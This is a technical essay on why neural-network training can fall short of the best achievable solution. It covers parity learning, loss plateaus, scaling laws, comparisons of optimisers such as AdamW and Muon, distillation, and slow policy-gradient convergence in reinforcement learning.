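A run can also stall because the gradient contains almost no information about the solution. The standard example is parity, where the input is a string of d random bits and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. A prediction that leaves out any bit in the subset is no better than a coin toss. If the subset is bits 3 and 8, for example, knowing only bit 3 does not help predict the label, so a partly correct solution is no more accurate than a random guess.

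With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible subsets of size 3 and about 10 billion of size 10. Yet if the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, easily finds the correct subset from little more than 50 examples.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) reports experiments that trained ReLU networks to compute parities of d bits. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d units, which is enough to represent every such parity. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

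Their explanation starts from the gradient. Let p be the network's output and h the target, with values of 1 and −1. For half the squared error, averaged over all inputs, the gradient is

∇F_h = E[p·∇p] − E[h·∇p]

Only the last term depends on the target. For each weight, it measures the correlation between the target and the slope of the output. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes. The squared correlations of one function with all 2^d parities therefore cannot add up to more than the mean square of that function. Averaged over all possible targets, the squared length of the last term is at most

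G² / 2^d

where G² bounds the mean squared length of ∇p. For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a length of at most about G/33,000. The noise in a gradient from m examples is of order G/√m, so a batch would need about a billion examples before the signal matched the noise. The bound holds for any network and any fixed setting of its weights.

This result does not quite prove that SGD fails, because training takes many steps and uses gradients on individual examples. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) both note that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from those gradients. The 2018 paper also conjectures that carefully chosen starting weights would let SGD learn random parities in polynomial time. For ordinary networks, however, the negative results have become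 stronger. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with added noise, fails to learn any fixed parity above some minimal size. This includes the parity of all the bits, where there is no subset to find. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits, so architecture matters.

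Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested a task that combines parity with image recognition. Each input consisted of k small images of a line sloping up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. Training on the label alone worked for one or two images and failed completely for three. When they added a loss for the slope in each image, the same network learned quickly. They measured the gradient at the start of training and found that its signal was tiny compared with its noise for three or more images. Other researchers had attributed a similar failure to local minima. Multiplication may have a milder version of the gradient problem, since knowing some of the products that contribute to a digit helps a little in predicting it.

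### Progress during a flat loss

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that SGD does learn parities of only a few bits. They trained 15 kinds of network to compute the parity of a hidden subset of 2 to 4 bits from inputs of 10 to 30 bits. In every setting, with a suitable step size, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. For most networks, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

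None of a million runs finished unusually early, as some would have if noise had moved the weights blindly until they happened to land on the solution. Runs with the same starting weights but different batches also took similar times, so chance events during training mattered little.

The first gradient already contains information about which bits are relevant. Suppose each input bit is 1 or −1 and the label is the product of the k relevant bits. Take a single ReLU neuron with all its weights at 1, and let the loss be minus the label times the neuron's output. The neuron is on when at least half the bits are 1. The slope for weight i is minus the average of the label times xᵢ over all inputs, counting zero when the neuron is off. If bit i is relevant, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise it gives a product of k + 1 bits, which usually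 correlates more weakly with whether the neuron is on. With five bits, of which the first two are relevant, the slope is −0.19 for each relevant weight and +0.06 for each of the others. Descent therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest, but one neuron still cannot compute the parity.

This clue weakens quickly as the subset grows. Detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples for a subset of k out of n bits, ignoring constant factors. With 50 bits, that is 2,500 examples for a subset of 3 and about 2 × 10^15 for a subset of 10. This is consistent with Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' bound, which averages over all subsets, most of which contain about half the bits.

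Barak and colleagues also found a sign of progress during the plateau. The largest change in any weight since the start of training kept growing, and it distinguished runs on real parities from runs on random labels. For an idealised network, they proved that gradient flow spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%. An engineer who stopped such a run just before the drop would probably conclude that it had failed. The networks were too small to fit all the parities with any fixed kernel, so they must have learned features, unlike networks in the lazy regime.

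Small transformers can also make progress while their loss barely changes. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add each number in a sequence to the one before it and keep the remainder after division by 17. The first output only copies the first input, and the network learned this quickly. Its loss then barely changed between steps 50 and 150, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose steadily.

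Gopalani and Hu then tested whether attention caused the plateau. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 during training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. Starting the network with the correct attention pattern removed the plateau, but starting with the correct weights in the other layers did not help. The network tended to repeat the same output during the plateau, and Gopalani and Hu saw similar repetition early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo. The interventions are good evidence that attention was a cause of the plateau in the small network, but the repetition only suggests that the same cause operates in language models.

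The bottleneck in attention may have several causes. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) describes a transformer whose attention stays fixed on symbols such as "=" and ";". This suppresses the gradient that would teach it to use the variables, until attention shifts and accuracy rises rapidly. Gopalani and Hu used attention without softmax to rule out this kind of vanishing gradient, and still found a plateau. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), heads first compete for the most useful pattern and then specialise one after another, as training moves from one saddle point to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the loss can also drop suddenly when many heads improve gradually, without any single part changing suddenly.

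### Planning several steps ahead

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) examined whether larger models can discover strategies that require several steps. It used star graphs, in which branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives the connections and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole path, in a single pass through its layers and without writing anything down. Each training run used branches of one length, and the loss depended only on the final answer.

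| Model | Method | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 7 |

The test was lenient, because a model passed at a given depth if it was reliably better than chance for at least one number of branches. Larger models did much better with many branches but only slightly better with long ones. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they could not rule out that training would take it beyond seven steps.

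Models fine-tuned on shorter planning problems solved some with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. So weights that solve some problems at these depths exist, but training on deep problems alone did not find them. Xu and colleagues cite results from Saparov and colleagues, who trained small transformers on a mixture of shallow and deep problems and got near-perfect planning over at least 15 steps.

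The small transformer failed differently from the multiplication network. It first learned to name any neighbour of the central node. On deeper problems it then memorised the training graphs, so its training loss kept falling while its accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance. It therefore failed to reach the optimum of the expected loss, not of the training loss. More data did not remove the limit for the open models, but cost restricted how much data Xu and colleagues could use for GPT-4o. Star graphs also lack the partial clues that many practical problems contain.

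### Changing the route

Curricula, temporary intermediate steps and auxiliary losses change the path that training takes, but not which solutions the network can represent. A curriculum presents easier problems first, so that each new solution is a small change from the last. Intermediate steps divide a large jump into parts that the network can learn separately. An auxiliary loss provides a gradient where the main loss has almost none.

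An auxiliary loss changes the objective during training. In multiplication this is harmless, because computing the running sums correctly is compatible with getting the answer right. If a network lacked the capacity to do both, the extra loss could change the optimum. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can also change the path training takes.

When a model still writes out its reasoning after training, each written token gives the network another pass through its layers, so the writing adds computation as well as changing how training reaches a solution. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the path solved 20-step graphs after only 20 updates. With implicit chain of thought, which removes the written steps by the end of training, the small transformer solved graphs with six steps and two branches but not more complex ones.

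Intermediate steps help only if the network can learn each of them. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), models wrote out partial products but still scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, one model computed the partial products correctly but then gave 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required models to sum as many as nine numbers in a single step.

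There is similar evidence for curricula. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that learning to combine long chains of facts generally requires a curriculum. The researchers started with chains of two facts and added longer ones each time accuracy reached 95%. In *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), two curricula clearly beat direct training on computing the parity of three bits out of eight. There are only 56 ways to choose those three bits, and the researchers used different step sizes for the methods they compared, so the experiment is weak evidence about harder problems.

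Scoring a network's intermediate answers during training can lead to a worse solution. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) studied a network that applies the same layers repeatedly to decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected. Each step lets information travel one link further. When the researchers scored the answer after every step, the network got about 65–70% of 12-link cases right after a single step, which is possible only by a shortcut. It then failed on longer paths, even with many steps available, because scoring the early answers had rewarded guessing.

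These remedies usually depend on someone knowing what the intermediate steps are. A broad data set can sometimes supply those steps without anyone planning it, as Saparov and colleagues' mixture of shallow and deep problems did. Internet text also contains easy and hard versions of many tasks, so a language model might learn tasks from it that it could not learn from the hard versions alone. But Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned models had already trained on such text and still stopped at five steps.

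## How close large-scale training comes to the best possible loss

The multiplication and parity experiments show that training can miss a solution by a wide margin on a hard task. For a large model trained on a broad mixture of text, the total shortfall could still be too small to matter. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows the lowest loss that any setting of a large language model's weights would give. Researchers can only change the training, keep the network the same, and see whether the loss goes lower.

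If it does, the reason may be that the usual method leads to a worse end point that further training would not improve, or that it is heading for the same end point more slowly. Or the change may have given the network better data, in which case the result is weak evidence about the optimiser.

### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess loss of a trained model into three parts. Let R(f) be the expected loss of a predictor f. Then

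R(f̃) − R(f*) = [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̃) − R(f_n)]

Here f* is the best predictor of any kind, f_F is the best one the network can represent, f_n is the one with the lowest loss on the n training examples, and f̃ is the one that training returns. The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the network. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having limited data. The third is the optimisation error, which comes from an incomplete search.

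Suppose the four expected losses are 1.00 for f*, 1.10 for f_F, 1.25 for f_n and 1.27 for f̃. A perfect optimiser would then lower the model's expected loss by only 0.02, while unlimited data would lower it by up to 0.15. The optimisation error, unlike the optimisation gap, can be negative, because stopping early can improve the expected loss.

Bottou and Bousquet used this split to explain why a poor optimiser can be the right choice. Full gradient descent gets within ρ of the lowest training loss in a number of steps that grows only with log(1/ρ), but each step goes through all n examples. SGD needs a number of steps that is proportional to 1/ρ and does not depend on n, and each step looks at only one example. If computing time is the limit, SGD can use the time it saves to process more data, which lowers the estimation error. The split also applies to deep networks, but the rates do not,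 because they were derived for convex losses and models that are linear in their weights.

### What a scaling law can measure

The best-known attempt to separate these errors in language models is a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

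L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the final losses of many training runs. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. They found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The table applies the formula to two models from their laboratory, DeepMind, which cost about the same to train.

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
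| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term, A/N^α | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove, and the size term as the approximation error. The data term covers both estimation and optimisation, because language models are usually trained on each text only once, so training never reaches the minimum of the loss on a fixed data set.

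This interpretation implies that a network trained on unlimited data would reach the best loss its size allows, but that is an assumption built into the formula. The formula was fitted only to losses that training reached. If training falls short of the best loss by an amount that depends on N, the fit includes that amount in the size term, and if the shortfall is the same at every size, the fit includes it in E. Suppose the best loss for N weights were really 1.50 + 200/N^0.34, and training on unlimited data always ended 0.19 + 206.4/N^0.34 above it. The measured losses would be the same, but a network of Chinchilla's size would have an optimisation gap of 0.23 however much data it was trained on.

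The fitted exponents are also ambiguous. For two-layer networks, theory suggests that the approximation error should shrink as 1/N^0.5, faster than the fitted 1/N^0.34. The slower rate could mean that text is harder to represent than the theory assumes, or that larger networks use their extra weights poorly. Even the division between size and data depends on the formula chosen. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got a better fit by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a further power, but the total then no longer splits into separate parts for size and data.

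The regularity of the losses does support the weaker claim that training gives repeatable results. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) rescaled the loss curves of models of different sizes so that they all ended at the same point, and the curves then fell on top of one another. When the step size shrank during training, the rescaled curves of different models differed less than those of a single model trained with different random seeds. This is further evidence against the old fear that a run's final loss depends on luck.

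This regularity doesn't show that training reaches the optimum, because a process that always stopped the same distance above it would be just as regular. The regularity also has limits. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts poorly when researchers fit it to small runs and apply it to much larger ones, and the errors grow with the difference in computing power.

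### Longer training and step-size schedules

The simplest way to look for an optimisation gap is to keep training. By the formula, unlimited data would lower the loss of a network of Chinchilla's size from 1.94 to 1.77, and the network would give the correct next token about 18% more probability on geometric average. This shortfall is twice as large as the size term, but it is due to slow progress or limited data, because the loss is still falling when the run ends.

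Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla gives a rough lower bound on such a shortfall. Both have 80 layers, and Gopher's are twice as wide, so a network of Gopher's size could copy Chinchilla almost exactly by setting its extra weights to zero. Gopher could therefore have had weights with about Chinchilla's loss, but its training did not reach them. The formula gives a difference in loss of about 0.057 before rounding. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text, though they warn that Chinchilla was trained on far more data and so may have seen more of the test text. Still, a generation of large models seems to have stopped well short of the lowest loss their weights allowed, mainly because engineers had trained them on too little data for their size.

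The final loss also depends on the step-size schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered the step size along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. They compared schedules as long as the run with schedules up to five times as long, which left the step size too high at the end. The final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than about 25% longer than the run. The network, the data and the number of updates were the same, so this was a failure of optimisation, likely caused by the extra noise from large steps. It is weak evidence of a worse end point, because lowering the step size later would probably remove most of the difference in loss.

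When data is scarce, the main difficulty in training longer is to avoid overfitting. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited models to 200 million tokens but allowed unlimited computing power. By improving regularisation and combining several models, it reached a loss that the standard recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to match. The improvement comes mostly from lower estimation error, and combining models also goes beyond what a single network of the original size can do.

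### Changing the optimiser

A more direct test is to train the same network on the same data with a different optimiser. If the new optimiser reaches a lower training loss, the old one's optimisation gap was at least the difference between the two losses.

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each layer's weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting the step for each weight separately. It takes a running average of the gradient matrix and replaces it with approximately the nearest orthogonal matrix. This makes the update equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions, so training progresses faster in directions where the gradient is weak. SOAP, which is designed for a similar purpose, rotates the gradient into directions better suited to Adam and then applies Adam.

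In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimisers on networks of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this for several network sizes and amounts of data. They measured an optimiser's speed-up by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, so a speed-up of 1.4 means AdamW needs 40% more.

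The best speed-up was about 1.4 times for the smallest networks, around 1.3 times for those with 300 and 520 million weights, and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the lower loss no longer led to better scores on standard tests. Poor tuning mattered more than the choice of optimiser. For a network of 100 million weights, correcting only the step size in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, which accounts for many of the larger gains that developers of new optimisers had reported.

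Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much these speed-ups would lower the loss, although it comes from other models and data. At Chinchilla's size and data, a speed-up of 1.1 would lower the loss by about 0.004 and a speed-up of 1.4 by about 0.015. Measuring speed-up assumes that AdamW would reach the lower loss with more data, so these results are evidence that AdamW makes slower progress. The comparison used the loss on new text, but training losses followed the same trend for all the optimisers, so better generalisation is unlikely to explain the speed-ups.

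The gains may shrink less with size than this suggests. Wen and colleagues predicted from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. In 2026, Khona, Vavre and colleagues reported in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and SOAP both beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion weights (8 billion active per token), trained on one to three trillion tokens. Part of the advantage came at very large batch sizes, where AdamW got worse. With batches of 100 million tokens, a trillion tokens allow only 10,000 updates, so an optimiser that makes more progress per update has a clear advantage.

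Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, measured how many updates a much better optimiser could save. Their method repeatedly makes a linear approximation of the network around the current weights and a quadratic approximation of the loss, then moves towards the quadratic's minimum. With extremely large batches, it reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 updates, compared with 292 for SOAP. Each update takes far more computation, so the method is a research tool and not a practical optimiser. It also cannot do better than Muon with small batches on the real loss, because it uses Muon to minimise each quadratic. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary updates are inefficient, but not that they lead to a worse solution.

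Whether AdamW is slower than Muon can depend on whether one counts data, updates or hours. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. But its updates took longer to compute, and AdamW did better on the two small language models for a given training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for image generators of 1.3 to 15 billion weights. Muon reached a lower loss over 60,000 updates at all four sizes, but AdamW reached the intermediate losses in fewer hours. A developer who chooses AdamW may therefore be accepting an optimisation gap on purpose, a choice that Bottou and Bousquet's analysis would support.

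*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to giving evidence of different end points. Its method, Hyperball, keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed and sets the length of each update relative to that size. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball had a 20–30% speed-up over AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and the advantage grew with longer training.

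They also trained a network of 130 million weights on between 1 and 128 billion tokens, choosing the best step size for each amount. The largest amount was about 50 times the usual recommendation of 20 tokens per weight. They then fitted curves to estimate the loss with unlimited data, which came to 3.065 for Muon with Hyperball and 3.079 for ordinary Muon.

Fixing the size of the matrices hardly changes what the network can represent, because other trained weights can rescale the signal. If a scaling law's size term measured only what the network can represent, the two limits should therefore be equal. Their difference of 0.014 suggests that ordinary Muon leaves a small gap that more data would not close. But both limits are extrapolations, and a slight error in either curve could produce a difference this small.

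At 8 billion weights, Hyperball with Muon reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's after 159 billion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, AdamW would need roughly 1.7 times as much data to match it, considerably more than the speed-up at 1.2 billion weights implies. Both runs used hand-picked settings, and a badly chosen step size can slow training by a factor of 2, so some of the difference may be due to tuning.

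All these comparisons measure only the loss. Two optimisers can reach similar losses but find different solutions. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that with enough pretraining data, AdamW models do better than Muon models after fine-tuning.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation is another way to look for better weights. A small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained, usually larger network (the teacher). *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) lists Ba and Caruana's 2014 work among the early demonstrations that shallow networks can learn from deep ones. If the student does better than the same network trained directly on the data, then direct training missed better weights.

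That argument leaves out the extra information in a teacher's output compared with an ordinary label. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. A network trained on 100 examples of the phrase can estimate the probability of "tea" only to within about 5 percentage points. A good teacher gives both probabilities with every example, so the student needs fewer examples. This reduces the estimation error even if the optimiser works no better.

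Busbridge and colleagues tested the limits of this advantage, using teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, and the teachers had trained on separate text. The students did better than the same networks trained directly when the number of tokens was modest, but direct training matched or outperformed them with enough tokens. When training the teacher counted towards the compute budget, direct training always did better.

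This is good evidence that, on ordinary text, distillation provides better data and faster progress but doesn't lower the final loss. In multiplication, by contrast, temporary intermediate steps led to a solution that direct training missed. A teacher's next-token probabilities don't break a hard problem into easier steps, so a student may miss the same solutions that a directly trained network misses. A better teacher can even make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a difference in learning capacity, which includes both what the student can represent and how well it can optimise, so this effect doesn't separate the two either.

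Distillation also allows a cleaner experiment, in which the lowest loss is known, because a student with the same architecture as its single teacher could reproduce the teacher's outputs exactly by copying its weights. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained such students from their own starting weights. With a small network and enough images of handwritten characters, student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of test images. With a larger network, ResNet-56, on photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed far below 99%, even with generated images added to the training data.

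The student could represent the solution, and Stanton and colleagues identify optimisation difficulties as a key reason it did not find it. This is stronger evidence of an optimisation gap than any comparison of language-model losses, because the optimum is known. The study also suggests that a gap need not be harmful, because with the smaller distillation sets the ResNet-56 student was more accurate on test images than its teacher, which would have been impossible if it had copied the teacher perfectly. However, image networks from 2021 are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current language models.

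### What each position can claim

Known improvements add little to a well-tuned run, which people can cite as evidence that training comes close enough to the optimum. Changing the optimiser typically lowers the loss by a few hundredths or less, and most of that reduction seems to come from faster progress. Distillation has not lowered the loss that training eventually reaches on ordinary text. The only estimate of a lasting difference in loss between optimisers is 0.014, which may be an extrapolation error. These results support the claim that a well-tuned run on plenty of data ends near the best average loss that current methods can reach with that network.

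Comparing training methods gives only a lower bound on the gap to the best possible loss, because the best known method may not be the best possible one. AdamW, Muon and SOAP all start from random weights and follow local gradients, so they could all miss the same solutions, as they probably would when learning the parity of a long bit string. Typical runs also have tighter budgets and less careful tuning than the best benchmark runs, and there is strong evidence that this leaves a measurable gap.

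A small gap in the average loss can also hide a large failure. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a middle digit of a product, and the network gives all ten digits equal probability instead of computing the right one. Its loss on those tokens is ln 10, or about 2.3, when it could be zero. This adds only 0.00023 to the average loss, which an engineer comparing loss curves would not notice. A speed-up of 1.1 at Chinchilla's scale lowers the loss by about twenty times as much.

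## Why reinforcement learning can settle on a mediocre policy

The language models in the previous section learned from text that people had written, so the data always contained the right next word, even when a model gave it a very low probability. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data. It makes attempts using its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. For a language model, a whole answer can count as one action.

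An answer that the policy never samples gives no gradient, however good it would have been. Training therefore depends on exploration, which means trying actions other than those that currently look best. Language models often explore only through the randomness of their sampling. (Whether a trained model comes to pursue reward as a goal is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

### The policy-gradient rule

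The simplest policy has one adjustable score θ_a for each action a, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π_a = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

If action a has reward r_a, the average reward is V = Σ_b π_b·r_b. Policy-gradient methods move the scores in the direction that increases V, so each score changes at the rate

dθ_a/dt = π_a·(r_a − V)

The difference r_a − V is the action's advantage. Because of the factor π_a, the score of an action the policy rarely chooses changes slowly, even if its advantage is large. Supervised training avoids this problem because, if a data set labels action a as correct, the usual loss raises its score at the rate 1 − π_a, which is greatest when the action is unlikely. For an action with probability 0.001, that rate is 0.999, while the policy-gradient rate is at most 0.001 for rewards between 0 and 1.

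Suppose there are three actions, and the policy starts with an average reward of about 0.09:

| | Best action | Mediocre action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.9 |
| Advantage at the start | 0.91 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Rate of change of the score | 0.0009 | 0.0802 | −0.0811 |

The best action has the largest advantage, but the mediocre action's score rises about 88 times as fast because the policy chooses it 99 times as often. With exact gradients and very small steps, the average reward reaches 0.89 after about 60 units of time (the number of updates multiplied by the step size). By then the policy chooses the mediocre action about 99% of the time, and the best action's advantage is only about 0.1.

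The best action's score rises throughout training, but for a long time the mediocre action's score rises faster. The probability of the best action falls to just under 0.00001 before it recovers, and the average reward stays close to 0.9 for about 1.3 million units of time, or 13 million updates at a step size of 0.1. If the mediocre action had a reward of 0, the policy would reach the best action in about 600 units, so almost all of the delay comes from the mediocre action being nearly as good as the best one. The policy is on a plateau, not at a local optimum, but almost any training run would end before the difference showed.

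In practice, training estimates the gradient from samples, which makes the problem worse. A common method samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. When the best action has a probability of 0.001, a group of 16 contains it about 1.6% of the time and contains the mediocre action about 81% of the time. Once the best action's probability has fallen to 0.00001, only about one group in 6,000 contains it.

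### Guarantees and how long they take

For problems small enough to write down as a table, value iteration always approaches the best policy. The table holds a value for each state, meaning the situation in which the agent has to act. Each sweep through the table replaces a state's value with the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1. A sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps reduce the error to 1% of its starting size. But the algorithm avoids the need to explore only because it is given every reward and the probability of every transition. A table of all the texts a language model could write would also be impossibly large.

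Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient also converges to the optimum in the limit, for a table of states with a separate score for each action, exact gradients and small steps (as described in Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021, *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*). Mei and colleagues then proved that getting within ε of the optimum takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε. Their bound also contains the factor 1/π_min², where π_min is the lowest probability of the best action during training. In the three-action example, that factor alone is more than 10 billion.

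Li and colleagues proved that the wait can be far longer. They constructed a chain of states with at most three actions each, where rewards come late and each state's best action depends on what the policy does further along. The policy starts with equal probabilities for all actions, training covers all starting states equally, and the gradients are exact, so a lack of exploration cannot be the cause. To bring the average shortfall in value below 0.07, policy gradient still needs at least

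(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates, where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which measures roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter.

This happens because policy gradient learns each state in the chain only after it has learned an earlier one. Up to constant factors, the time to learn a state is at least the time to learn the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, then, ignoring constants, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Like Du and colleagues' function with many saddles, the chain was designed as a worst case, and the theorem doesn't give the constants needed to estimate the time for a practical problem. But it does rule out a general guarantee that policy gradient gets near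 the optimum in reasonable time.

The natural policy gradient avoids much of the delay by correcting for the way softmax turns scores into probabilities. In the three-action example, this removes the factor π_a, so the best action's score gains on the mediocre one's at a constant rate of 0.1, and the two actions become equally likely after about 46 units of time. When each state has its own scores, the number of updates the method needs does not grow with the number of states. Li and colleagues see this as a reason why PPO, a popular related method, works well in practice. But these results also assume exact gradients. A learner that relies on samples cannot estimate the best action's advantage until it has tried that action, whichever update rule it uses.

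### Failing to explore and failing to learn

An agent may end up with a poor policy because it never found good behaviour during training, or because it found good behaviour but didn't learn to repeat it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed distinguishing these cases by comparing the average score of the best 5% of all training episodes with the average score of the learned policy. A small difference suggests that the agent needs better exploration, while a large one suggests that it has already produced good behaviour but has not learned it.

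Berseth trained agents on video games and simulated robots with four random seeds, using PPO and DQN, which predicts the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest value. The gap between the learned policy's performance and the agent's best experience was small on HalfCheetah, an easy running task. It was large on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, where the policy's average score stayed near zero although it had produced many episodes with much higher scores. On a set of five Atari games, both methods achieved only a little over 30% of the performance in their best experience. Across all the experiments, he estimates that performance in the best experience was two to three times that of the learned policy.

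Two attempts to improve the agents widened the difference between their scores and their best experience. Adding a reward for visiting unfamiliar states raised the scores, but it raised the best experience by more. Replacing a three-layer network with the larger ResNet-18 on Atari games also widened the difference, as did adding layers on HalfCheetah. In the supervised experiments in earlier sections, by contrast, extra weights mostly made training easier. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the training data change as the policy changes.

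The measure overstates the problem when scores vary by luck. If a policy's scores follow a normal distribution, the best 5% average about two standard deviations above the mean even when there is nothing left to learn. Berseth therefore also used games without randomness, in which replaying a recorded sequence of actions reproduces its score exactly. The learned policies still fell short of their best sequences in these games. However, DQN takes some random actions during training to explore, and these caused some of the shortfall. When he switched them off, its policy did well on simplified versions of Breakout and Space Invaders and came close to the best 5% on Breakout. The results are good evidence that exploration is not the only bottleneck, but it is uncertain exactly how much of the gap comes from agents failing to learn from their best experience.

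### Reward errors that help or hinder

If mediocre actions can hold up training, the most accurate reward may not be the best one to train on. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compared training softmax policies on the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, with training them on a proxy reward. They proved that if the best output starts with a low enough probability compared with a mediocre one, training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on a proxy that gives the mediocre output the lowest possible reward. Under the true reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output, and the gradient almost vanishes once a single output has nearly all the probability.

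This result sorts reward errors by their effect on training:

- A reward that is too low for a mediocre output can help, because it keeps the policy away from it.
- A wrong reward that is still below the starting average usually does little harm, unless the output is one of the best, because the output does not gain probability.
- A wrong reward for a very unlikely output also has little effect over a limited training time.
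- A middling reward for a bad but likely output can stall training, even if the best output still has the highest reward.

The proof assumes that learning about one output does not affect another's score. If the best and mediocre outputs have opposing features, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best one. If they have similar features, rewarding the mediocre output can also raise the best one's score, and the policy may not stall. The theory also assumes a single question and exact gradients.

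Shang and colleagues compared two rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on requests that each came with two formatting rules, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each rule the model followed, and the other gave one point only if it followed both. When the model initially followed one rule much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier rule, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When it initially followed the two rules about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

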